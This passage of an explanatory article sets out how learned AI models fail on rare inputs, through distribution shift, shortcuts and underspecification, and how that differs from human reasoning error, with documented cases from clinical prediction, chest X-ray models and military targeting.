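# Unpredictable AI failures in medicine and warfare, and how statistical failure differs from reasoning error

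## What is a statistical failure, and what is a reasoning error?

An unpredictable AI failure is a wrong output from a system that usually performs well, on an input nobody had flagged as dangerous. Most current AI systems learn from examples. They can match or beat human experts on average and still fail badly on cases that were rare in those examples. Hospitals and armed forces now use such systems, and a single failure there can kill. These failures also arise differently from the errors a person makes while working through a problem, which affects who can notice them and what might have prevented them.

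A hypothetical case illustrates the difference. A 41-year-old woman with a persistent cough has a chest CT scan, which shows a rare tumour, a sarcoma of the lung. The hospital runs the scan through an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. Its developers trained it on 200,000 scans, four of which showed this type of tumour. The classifier returns "no malignancy" with 97 per cent confidence.

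Now suppose that the hospital has no classifier and a doctor reads the same scan. She sees the tumour's shadow but takes it for a scar, because she knows that the patient had pneumonia in the winter and that pneumonia can leave one. She never opens the scan from March, on which the shadow was half the size. The patient goes home untreated in both cases, but a colleague could retrace the doctor's steps and find where she went wrong. The classifier took no such steps. It calculated a score by multiplying and adding the numbers that made up the image.

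### How a learned model works

A learned model is a function, a procedure that turns an input into an output, and its behaviour comes from fitting it to examples rather than from written rules. Earlier AI relied largely on rules. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes programs that apply formal logic to a store of facts and rules, and notes that navigation software still finds routes by related methods. Such programs work poorly on messy measurements such as medical scans, because no radiologist could write down, in terms of pixel values, everything that makes a shadow malignant.

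The developer of a classifier therefore collects scans, each stored as a long list of brightness values and paired with the right answer, say 1 for a tumour and 0 for none. The developer then chooses a general form of function, today usually a neural network, which consists of layers of simple arithmetic units with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A learning algorithm runs the scans through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers and adjusts the weights to shrink the gap, repeating these steps until the fit is good enough. The developer then fixes the weights and deploys the model. According to Stadelmann and colleagues, the vast majority of deployed systems learn nothing further.

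The developer cannot predict the model's accuracy from theory, so the developer measures it on a test set, a collection of examples held back for the purpose. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, specifies in its *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* that test data are "never shown to the algorithm during training". The resulting score is an average, and it applies to next year's patients only if they resemble those in the test set.

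Stadelmann and colleagues compare programming a rule with fitting a model to data, using the curve *y* = *x*² as a toy problem. A program that multiplies *x* by itself gets every point right. A model fitted to eleven slightly inaccurate points follows the curve closely where the points are close together and strays from it where they are far apart. It still returns a number there, with no warning that the number may be wrong.

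Many classifiers attach a confidence to each output. A classifier is well calibrated if that confidence matches how often it is right. In the FDA's example, if a well-calibrated model gives patients a 20 per cent probability of breast cancer, about 20 in every 100 of them have the disease. A model can be well calibrated across all patients and still be grossly overconfident about the few who have an unusual tumour. Such overconfidence can prevent abstention, in which a system declines to decide a case and passes it to someone else. If a hospital sent every scan with a confidence below 90 per cent to a radiologist, the woman's scan, at 97 per cent, would not be sent.

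The training distribution is the mix of cases, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. A rare input, or edge case, is a case of a kind that the training data contained seldom or never. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model trained on and those it meets in use. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2020) gives the formal version. Let *X* be the image and *Y* the diagnosis, and let *P*(*X*, *Y*) be the probability of meeting that image together with that diagnosis. A shift has occurred when

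*P*<sub>training</sub>(*X*, *Y*) ≠ *P*<sub>use</sub>(*X*, *Y*).

If nobody can assume anything about how the two distributions differ, the model's performance in use can be arbitrarily poor.

New scanners, new software and new diseases can all cause a shift. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) describes a model trained to predict deaths from COVID-19 using patients from before vaccination. Once most patients are vaccinated, the model would dangerously overestimate their risk of dying. Doctors also meet unfamiliar situations, and *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) observes that they then have to proceed cautiously, while a machine learning system may miss the change and keep making wrong predictions with confidence.

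Rare inputs and distribution shift often occur together, but either can occur alone. If the woman's sarcoma is as rare in the clinic as it was in the training data, there has been no shift, but the classifier can still miss it. A shift can also happen without any rare cases, when only the proportions of common cases change.

It can also expose a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not reliably linked to it in the world. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) mentions traces that a particular scanner leaves in its images. If the hospital with the sickest patients owns that scanner, the traces predict disease there but stop doing so when the model is used elsewhere. The paper also cites a review in which 81 per cent of 86 radiology algorithms lost accuracy on outside data.

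A language model is a learned model that developers fit to an enormous quantity of writing. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Those steps can look much like the doctor's train of thought, which makes a reasoning model's errors harder to classify than an image classifier's.

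### Defining the two failures

A statistical failure is a wrong output caused by a mismatch between the fitted function and the world for that kind of input. A reasoning error is a wrong conclusion caused by a false premise, an invalid step or an omitted consideration in deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. The doctor was right that the patient had had pneumonia and that pneumonia leaves scars, but she omitted to ask whether the shadow had grown, which would have been strong evidence against a scar.

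Both definitions concern causes, and either kind of failure can lead to the same missed tumour, so the outcome alone cannot show which kind occurred. A statistical failure also differs from an ordinary software fault, because the classifier ran as its developers built it and its code contains no faulty line.

Not every disappointing output counts as a failure. Suppose that one in ten patients with a certain faint shadow on a scan has cancer, and that nothing in the scan distinguishes that patient from the other nine. A model that reports a 10 per cent risk for all ten has estimated the risk as well as the scan allows, even though one of them has cancer.

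### Slips and mistakes

The psychology of human error does not support assigning statistical failures to machines and reasoning errors to people. James Reason, a British psychologist who became an authority on accidents, began studying error in the early 1970s, after a howling cat interrupted him while he was making tea and he spooned cat food into the teapot. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of one of Reason's last books, retells the story and explains the distinction he later drew between slips and mistakes. A slip is a sound plan carried out badly, as with the cat food, while a mistake is an inadequate plan carried out exactly as intended.

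That is a slight simplification. Reason's 1990 definition, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, covers any failure of execution or memory, whether or not the plan was adequate. Failures of memory are called lapses.

Reason gives medical examples of slips and mistakes in his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A physician who writes 5 milligrams on a prescription instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A junior doctor who gives a patient with kidney disease the usual dose of an antibiotic, not knowing that the disease calls for a smaller one, has made a mistake. Researchers still use this division. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (2026) sorts doctors' faulty orders into planning errors and execution errors.

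Slips are common in practice. For *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?* (2018), researchers interviewed nursing staff about errors they had been involved in. Sixteen of the errors were slips or lapses and five were mistakes. In one slip, a busy, experienced nurse saw the word "codeine" on a prescription that had just changed to codeine alone, but gave the patient their usual co-codamol (codeine combined with paracetamol). She knew what to give but gave something else. A newly qualified nurse made a mistake by acting on a false belief about how many "when required" doses a patient could have in a day.

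Reasoning errors fall under what Reason calls mistakes. A doctor who sees a tumour but explains it away has reasoned badly. If the doctor had been tired and missed the shadow, Reason would have classed the error as a slip, not a mistake, because he counts the failure to detect a signal as a failure of recognition. Inspectors are more likely to miss a defect when they are in a hurry, expect to find nothing in that spot or have just found another defect close by.

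Some slips resemble statistical failures in that past frequency overrides what is in front of the person. Reason mentions train drivers who occasionally see a red signal as green because it has always been green when they reached that point on the line. But a driver who looks again may see red, while running a classifier with fixed weights on the same image again does not help.

### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

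Writers on AI call systems unpredictable in three different senses, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A system's output is *variable* when the same input can produce different answers. Language models often vary in this way because the software usually picks each next word partly by chance. Variation can be harmless, as when a model words the same correct diagnosis in different ways.

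A failure may be *unforeseeable*, meaning that nobody can say beforehand which inputs will produce it. Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, used the word in this sense when the institute published his report on data and autonomous systems. He said that all complex weapons fail, but that the ways autonomous ones fail are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable".

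An error may also be *unintelligible*, meaning that people can't make sense of it even after the fact. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a reasoning model that received a question about a surgeon, "who is the boy's father", who cannot operate on the boy because the boy is his son. Asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, the model answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother. A nearly identical riddle, in which "mother" is the right answer, is common on the web, and training had fitted the model to that version. The error looks absurd to a reader but fairly natural to someone who knows how training works, so unintelligibility depends partly on the observer.

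An ordinary image classifier with fixed weights gives the same output each time it receives the same input. The FDA calls such a model "locked". If the woman's scan is run a thousand times, the answer will be "no malignancy", at 97 per cent, every time. Even so, nobody knew in advance that the model would get this scan wrong, and a radiologist looking at an obvious mass may find the output baffling. The word "stochastic" in the title of Stadelmann and colleagues' paper refers to the probabilistic way in which a model fits its data, and a model that is stochastic in that sense can still give the same output every time.

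Policy documents do not always distinguish the senses of "unpredictable". Holland Michel (2020) does so in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, asking both that AI do what people expect and that it do so for intelligible reasons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons are those that, once activated, select and strike targets without further human intervention. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines the unpredictable ones as those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The ban could therefore cover a perfectly repeatable weapon if people cannot sufficiently understand or explain how it works.

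### Why medicine and war raise the stakes

In medicine and warfare, an error such as a missed cancer or a strike on the wrong vehicle may be impossible to undo, whereas a bad film recommendation only wastes an evening. A high average score does not help the person harmed. Rare cases are also unusually important in both fields. The patient with a strange tumour is often the one who most needs the scan read correctly, and an army needs its targeting software to recognise a single school bus among a hundred military trucks.

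Time is often short. In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) imagine a missile-defence system that mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches. It fires interceptors on its own, because a few seconds' delay could mean a miss. Chinese commanders see the interceptors on radar, believe they are under attack and order a retaliatory strike. When a human does have a say, haste encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

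War adds an opponent who produces unfamiliar inputs on purpose. In another of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, insurgents steal a targeting system's code and work out which painted patterns it will mistake for an enemy vehicle. They paint those patterns on school buses, and analysts under pressure order strikes on them. The October 2025 edition of the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* lists hacking, spoofing (feeding false signals to a sensor) and deception among battlefield hazards, and concludes that autonomous weapons are "inherently less reliable" in armed conflict than in peacetime. The training data may also be poor. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) names the quality, availability and biases of military data as possible sources of unpredictable and harmful outcomes.

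## Why does a model that is accurate on average fail on rare inputs?

Training lowers a model's average error, and a rare kind of case hardly affects that average. A handful of examples also does little to determine what the model will output for the next case of that kind, but the model still returns an answer.

### How an average hides a rare group

A learning algorithm typically reduces the average error over all its training examples, usually counting each example once. In the hypothetical lung classifier's training set, 4 scans out of 200,000 showed the woman's type of tumour, so a model that got all four wrong would lose only 0.002 percentage points of accuracy. Testing would probably not reveal the problem. A test set of 10,000 scans with the same mix would contain an average of 0.2 scans showing this type of tumour, and would have about a four-in-five chance of containing none.

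Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes a model's probability of failure as a sum over all possible inputs. Each input that the model gets wrong adds its own probability of turning up. Sorting the inputs into groups gives a more convenient version:

total error = *p*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *p* is a group's share of all cases and *e* is the model's error rate within that group. Suppose that 99 per cent of cases are common and the model gets 2 per cent of them wrong, while 1 per cent are rare and it gets 60 per cent of those wrong. Then

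total error = 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.0258, or 2.58 per cent.

The developer can truthfully advertise an accuracy of more than 97 per cent, and a buyer would have no hint that the model fails on most rare cases. Now suppose that a specialist hospital installs the model, and that rare cases make up 20 per cent of its patients:

total error = 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.136, or 13.6 per cent.

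The error rate has risen more than fivefold, although the model is the same and is no worse at either kind of case.

The formula also shows why training may neglect the rare group. Eliminating every error on rare cases would lower the original total by 0.6 percentage points. Cutting the error rate on common cases from 2 to 1.4 per cent would lower it by about as much, although the two improvements would affect patients very differently. The algorithm also has 99 times as many common cases to learn from.

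A total error of 2.58 per cent is an average across patients, and the risk for a particular patient can be higher or lower. A model with fixed weights gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input, so the chance lies in which inputs it receives.

Average accuracy can also mislead when one decision depends on many outputs. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a visual inspection system that classifies 95 per cent of images correctly but needs up to 30 images to cover a large item. The chance that it gets all 30 right is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 21.5 per cent, which leaves a 78.5 per cent chance of at least one error. About one such item in five would therefore be inspected without an error, so their conclusion that every use of the system should be expected to give a wrong overall result is a little too strong.

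The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so that a mistake on one image does not change the chance of a mistake on the next. Images of the same item share its material and lighting, so errors may well cluster. If the model got either all 30 images of an item right or all 30 wrong, only 5 per cent of items would have an error.

Clustering helps in that example, but it can also be dangerous. Pai analyses a system that warns pilots about no-entry signs while they taxi. It takes 12 successive images and confirms a sign if the model detects one in at least six of them. If the model misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, the system overlooks about 5 signs in 100,000 when the misses are independent, but one in ten when they always come together. Pai accepts that successive images of a runway are not independent, and says engineers must therefore verify the system on realistic,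 correlated images. An unusual sign is likely to cause such clustering because it is unusual in all 12 images.

### What happens where examples are thin

The weighting of groups explains only part of the failure. A large neural network often has enough parameters to fit nearly all its training examples, including the four rare tumours, but it can still miss a fifth rare tumour that it was not trained on.

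Stadelmann and colleagues' toy example, a curve fitted to eleven points near a parabola, shows why. Where the points are close together, a curve that strayed far from the parabola would miss some of them, and the algorithm would correct it. No point constrains the curve in the wide gap between the eighth and ninth points, so a more flexible function, such as a deep neural network, could zigzag wildly there without increasing the training error.

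The curve's shape in the gap depends largely on the type of function the developer chose. If the developer had allowed only parabolas, the fit would probably have been good there too, because the points on either side would have determined the whole curve. But that works only if the developer already knows that the answer is a parabola, and nobody knows the corresponding formula for lung tumours.

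The gap in the toy problem is also easy to see because each input is a single number, so anyone can plot the points. A CT scan consists of millions of numbers, so a developer can't plot the training scans and look for empty regions. A scan that looks ordinary to a radiologist may be far from every training example in the features the network uses.

### How shortcuts form

Even with plentiful data, a model can learn the wrong rule if that rule gives the right answer for most of the examples. An army might train a classifier on 10,000 photographs, half of military trucks and half of school buses. If the trucks are on dirt and the buses are on asphalt in 98 per cent of them, a function that uses only the ground will classify 98 per cent of the photographs correctly. The ground's texture may also be easier to extract from the pixels than the shape of a vehicle that appears at many angles and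 distances. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights towards whatever reduces the error, with no information about which feature matters to the army.

Only 200 photographs in the set break the pattern. These rare inputs are the only evidence that the ground is the wrong feature to use. The ground-based function gets all of them wrong, including every bus on a dirt road, but still scores about 98 per cent on a test set drawn from the same collection. If the army then used it in a region with few paved roads, it would label most school buses as trucks. The next section describes shortcuts of this kind that researchers have found in hospital systems.

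### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the truck example, a model that used shape could beat one that used the ground, but often several rules do equally well on the available data, and the test score can't be used to choose between them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The toy curve has this problem because many different curves pass close to all eleven points, and they would all score nearly the same on a test that used only points from the crowded stretches.

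In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe how their team trained 50 image classifiers with the same design and data, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The 50 models scored almost identically on the standard test for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team then tested them on photographs degraded by, for instance, blurring or changes in contrast. On some of these tests, the models' accuracy varied by orders of magnitude more than it had on the clean photographs. A model's accuracy on one kind of degradation also did not reliably predict its accuracy on another.

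The team found the same pattern in medical models. Ten classifiers that detected diabetic eye disease performed similarly on photographs from familiar cameras, but their performance differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data. Their calibration also differed on that camera, so predictions made with 90 per cent confidence could be correct at different rates in two models that had looked interchangeable. In a separate experiment, skin-disease classifiers with different random seeds had similar overall accuracy but varied more in their accuracy on particular skin types.

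These were research models, not products, and the team deliberately validated them only on randomly held-out data. A developer who also tested on new cameras could have seen the differences between the eye models, but would have had to think of that test without any hint from the ordinary test score.

### Why confidence can stay high far from the data

One might expect a classifier's confidence to fall when it receives something unfamiliar. A simplified lung classifier shows why it may not. Suppose that it uses one feature, the roughness of a shadow's edge, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most harmless shadows in the training data score between 3 and 5, and most malignant ones between 5 and 7, with some overlap. A standard method fits an S-shaped curve to these data:

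confidence that the shadow is harmless = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(5 − *x*)</sup>)

where *x* is the roughness and *e* is about 2.718. At a roughness of 5, on the boundary between the two categories, the confidence is 50 per cent. At 3, near the smooth end of the ordinary harmless shadows, it is 88 per cent. Now a rare tumour arrives with an unusually smooth edge and scores 1.5, where the training data contain almost nothing. The formula gives 97 per cent. The classifier is more confident about this tumour than about nearly all the harmless shadows in its training data, because its confidence depends on the distance from the boundary, and not on whether similar examples exist.

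Stadelmann and colleagues describe a classifier as estimating *P*(*Y* | *X*), the probability of each diagnosis given the image. A very low *P*(*X*), the probability of encountering such an image at all, would be a useful warning, but an ordinary classifier does not calculate it. Its probabilities must also add up to 100 per cent across its categories, so a classifier whose only categories are "tumour" and "no tumour" will divide the 100 per cent between those two even when given a photograph of a cat.

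Neural networks use many features, but most classifiers end with a similar formula. Their confidence sometimes falls on unfamiliar images, but ordinary training does not ensure that it will.

### Facts that appear only once

Language models have a version of this problem with facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) quantified it by studying hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. Their result applies to base models, which are language models that have been trained to fit a large body of text but haven't yet gone through the later stages that make them useful assistants.

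A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated base model's error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least roughly 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Language models rarely get national capitals wrong, because each capital appears in the training data many times.

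Counting the facts that appear once, which a model might well remember, helps estimate how many facts are missing altogether. The method goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a clinic lists the diagnoses of 1,000 patients, and 30 of them have a diagnosis nobody else on the list has. The estimated chance that the next patient will have a diagnosis not on the list is then 30 in 1,000, or 3 per cent. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthday facts in a body of text appear once, about a fifth of future birthday questions will probably concern people whose birthdays the text never gave. A model that answers one of those questions with a date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

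The full bound appears in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. With a probability of at least 99 per cent,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, *m* is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, *N* is the number of training examples and *δ* measures miscalibration. For birthdays, *m* is 364. With *s* at 20 per cent, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18 per cent. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model that would be wrong about 20 per cent of the time in this case, so the bound is close to the best that a calibrated model can do.

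The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that the right answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions come from the same distribution as the training examples. Real training data contain plenty of errors, and real facts can be phrased in many ways. Kalai and colleagues expect both of these departures from the assumptions to make hallucinations more common.

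The theorem assumes that the model is calibrated, and its result may not hold without that assumption. Calibration here has a narrower meaning than agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. It requires that the texts to which the model gives a probability above a certain threshold have the same total probability under the model as in the training distribution. Roughly, if documents usually follow the words "was born on" with a date, a calibrated base model will usually produce a date too, even for someone whose birthday it has never seen.

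A finished system doesn't have to imitate documents in this way. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out that a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated in the theorem's sense. Later training can also move a language model away from this calibration. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before a later stage of training and less so afterwards. After such a change, the theorem no longer guarantees a minimum rate of error, though the change does not by itself make a model more truthful.

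Declining to answer can greatly reduce a model's errors. On a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered slightly fewer questions correctly but gave far fewer wrong answers, because it often declined to answer. Finished models still guess partly because most tests give no credit for "I don't know", a problem discussed later.

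### Would more data solve the problem?

Larger and more varied training data often helps. A few extra points in the gap would pin down the toy curve, and enough photographs of buses on dirt roads would make the ground a poor guide to what a picture shows. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports that image classifiers first trained on far larger collections did better on degraded photographs but remained underspecified. In its tests, models first trained on 300 million images still varied with the random seed in much the same way.

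Examples of rare diseases are also hard to collect. The woman's type of tumour appeared in 1 of every 50,000 scans, so a developer collecting scans at random would need about 50 million to get 1,000 examples. The developer could instead repeat each of the four existing scans 10,000 times. That would raise the tumour's share of the training set to about 17 per cent, so errors on it would greatly affect the average. But the set would still contain only four patients with the tumour, and the network might fit the peculiarities of those four without learning what the disease looks like in anyone else. Collecting more cases from specialist hospitals would work better, provided the developer knew which disease to look for.

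Adding more data does not remove a shortcut if the new data have the same gap as the old. If every bus in the collection is on asphalt, a million photographs are no better than 10,000 for teaching a model that the ground is irrelevant. A hundred photographs of buses on dirt roads would be more useful.

Other errors have little to do with a shortage of examples. Publications usually appear in many places, such as CVs and reference lists, but language models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues (2026) suggest that the network may be a poor way of representing such information, since a simple database of titles would be more reliable. The 2025 paper reports that in ten trials, the language model DeepSeek-V3 counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Such models receive text in chunks that can contain several letters, which makes it harder to count them. DeepSeek-R1,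 a reasoning model, spelled the word out and got the right answer. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two had similar training data, so they attribute the difference mainly to the model.

Finally, some answers are not in any data that a developer could collect. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that some questions are unanswerable regardless of the model's size or search ability. A person's birthday may never have been published, and nobody has scans of a disease that has yet to emerge. The model should abstain in such cases, but adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text is not enough to make it do so. Under the theorem, a calibrated base model still makes the errors when its training text includes such examples.

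## How have clinical prediction and imaging systems failed?

The lung classifier in the earlier sections is invented, but researchers have documented similar failures in real systems that score patients or read their X-rays. All of these systems had done well on test data that resembled their training data. Some had learned a pattern that was true of past patients but misleading as a guide to treatment, and some relied on a shortcut. Others did badly on a subgroup hidden within a broad diagnosis, or were used on patients unlike those in their training data. Several of the failures had more than one of these causes.

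Most of the studies measure performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect system has an AUC of 1. The AUC reflects only how well a system ranks patients, so a system with a high AUC can still be badly calibrated.

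### True patterns that mislead

In the mid-1990s, a large US project tested whether machine learning could help decide which pneumonia patients needed hospital care. The models estimated each patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted scores for the patient's characteristics. The researchers nevertheless judged the networks too risky to use on real patients.

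Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. A less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned from the project's data that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. According to Caruana's account in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real. They considered asthma such a serious risk that hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients who had it at once, often to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia.

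The data therefore supported an estimate of

*P*(death | asthma, usual care),

but to decide whom to send home, a hospital needed

*P*(death | asthma, sent home).

The first probability was low because these patients usually received intensive treatment. A hospital that acted on the prediction would have withdrawn the treatment that kept that probability low.

No test set drawn from the same records could have revealed the danger, because its patients had also received usual care. The asthma rule would have made predictions about them more accurate. The team found the rule only because one of the models was readable, and inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too. They could have repaired the networks, for example by leaving out asthma, but they worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps one that made pregnancy look protective. They used logistic regression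 instead, in which they could change the weight on asthma.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a newer kind of readable model. It adds up risk scores for individual characteristics and for a few pairs of characteristics. A doctor can inspect the scores for each characteristic as a graph. The model slightly outperformed logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.84, but it also contained the asthma pattern. It gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as well, patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. A doctor can erase or redraw a misleading graph, but only after recognising that it is misleading.

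Researchers caught the project's asthma rule before any patient depended on it. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model with a related flaw to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs and needs rapid treatment. Epic Systems, a large supplier of health-record software, released the model in 2018. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed 67 per cent of the 2,552 patients who had sepsis. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. It also added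 little to what doctors were already doing, since it flagged just 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traces the discrepancy to how Epic labeled sepsis cases. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team applied a clinical definition and did not credit the model for alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

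Epic's own test did not expose the problem because it used the same labels as the training data. Singh criticizes Epic's analysis for relying on a definition of little use to hospitals or patients, but does not call the analysis wrong. On that view, the model fitted its labels tolerably well, and the problem began when people chose the premise that sepsis starts when a clinician responds to it. A human reasoning error can therefore cause a model's statistical failures.

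### Shortcuts to the hospital and the dataset

The misleading information in the pneumonia and sepsis models came from clinicians' decisions, but in X-ray models it can come from the image itself, including parts with no medical meaning. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images. Mount Sinai had many inpatients who were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and its labels also counted pneumonia more liberally.

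A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each original hospital separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

The difference in pneumonia rates explains how the combined score could be higher than the score on either collection alone. About 91 per cent of the pneumonia cases in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. Suppose a program ignores the image and scores every Mount Sinai patient higher than every NIH patient. Given a random patient with pneumonia and a random patient without it, the program ranks them correctly with a probability of about 0.91 × 0.80, or 0.73. In about another quarter of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital and tie, which counts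 as half right. The AUC is then roughly 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program and measured an AUC of 0.861.

A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but the tokens were not essential, since most regions of an image were enough to identify NIH as its source.

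This showed that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia networks used it. To test whether they did, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall pneumonia rate was 5 per cent in every group, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
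|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more the two rates differed, the better the networks did at the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, because that collection had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the networks were using the hospital as a clue. This shortcut raises scores on an ordinary test set, which contains the same hospitals with the same rates.

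Training at a single hospital does not rule out the problem. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers and had pneumonia rates of 41.1 and 32.8 per cent respectively. A network correctly identified which of the two an image came from in all 6,254 test cases. The emergency department's images were also stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images themselves.

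One remedy is to train a network so that its output does not depend on a known clue. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) did this for the direction in which the X-rays passed through the patient's chest, and the resulting classifier outperformed a standard one on data from an outside hospital. The method requires someone to name the clue, and the clue and the disease must occur separately in at least some images.

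Many early COVID-19 detectors failed the second requirement. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) built detectors the same way developers had. All the positive images came from a public collection assembled from published figures and other online sources, and the negative images mainly from the NIH hospital. Any feature that distinguished the two sources, such as the style of lettering, therefore predicted the diagnosis almost perfectly.

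The models reached an AUC of about 0.99 on held-out images from the same sources as their training data, but lost about half of their advantage over chance on images from other hospitals. The researchers then reversed the experiment, training on a collection from a single region, where they expected fewer differences between positive and negative images. The drop was similar, with AUCs on outside images of 0.70 and 0.76 across the two experiments.

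To find out what the models were using, DeGrave and colleagues mapped the pixels that most affected the output. These maps often highlighted text markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. The team then altered the images. In one X-ray of a COVID-19 patient, they replaced the left/right marker with one from a COVID-negative image, and the model's odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280. Its output still corresponded to a probability above 98 per cent, so the marker was only one of several clues. Some of the others may have been real signs of disease, since the analysis also highlighted changes in the lungs.

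The paper also warns that outside testing, which had exposed the problem, can miss shortcuts that work at many hospitals. If men test positive more often than women everywhere, a model that recognises a patient's sex can do better than chance at a new hospital without detecting any disease. DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), his department at the University of Washington, that clinical use of the models was probably "rare or nonexistent". At least one had reached several hospitals, but perhaps only for research.

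### Subgroups hidden inside a diagnosis

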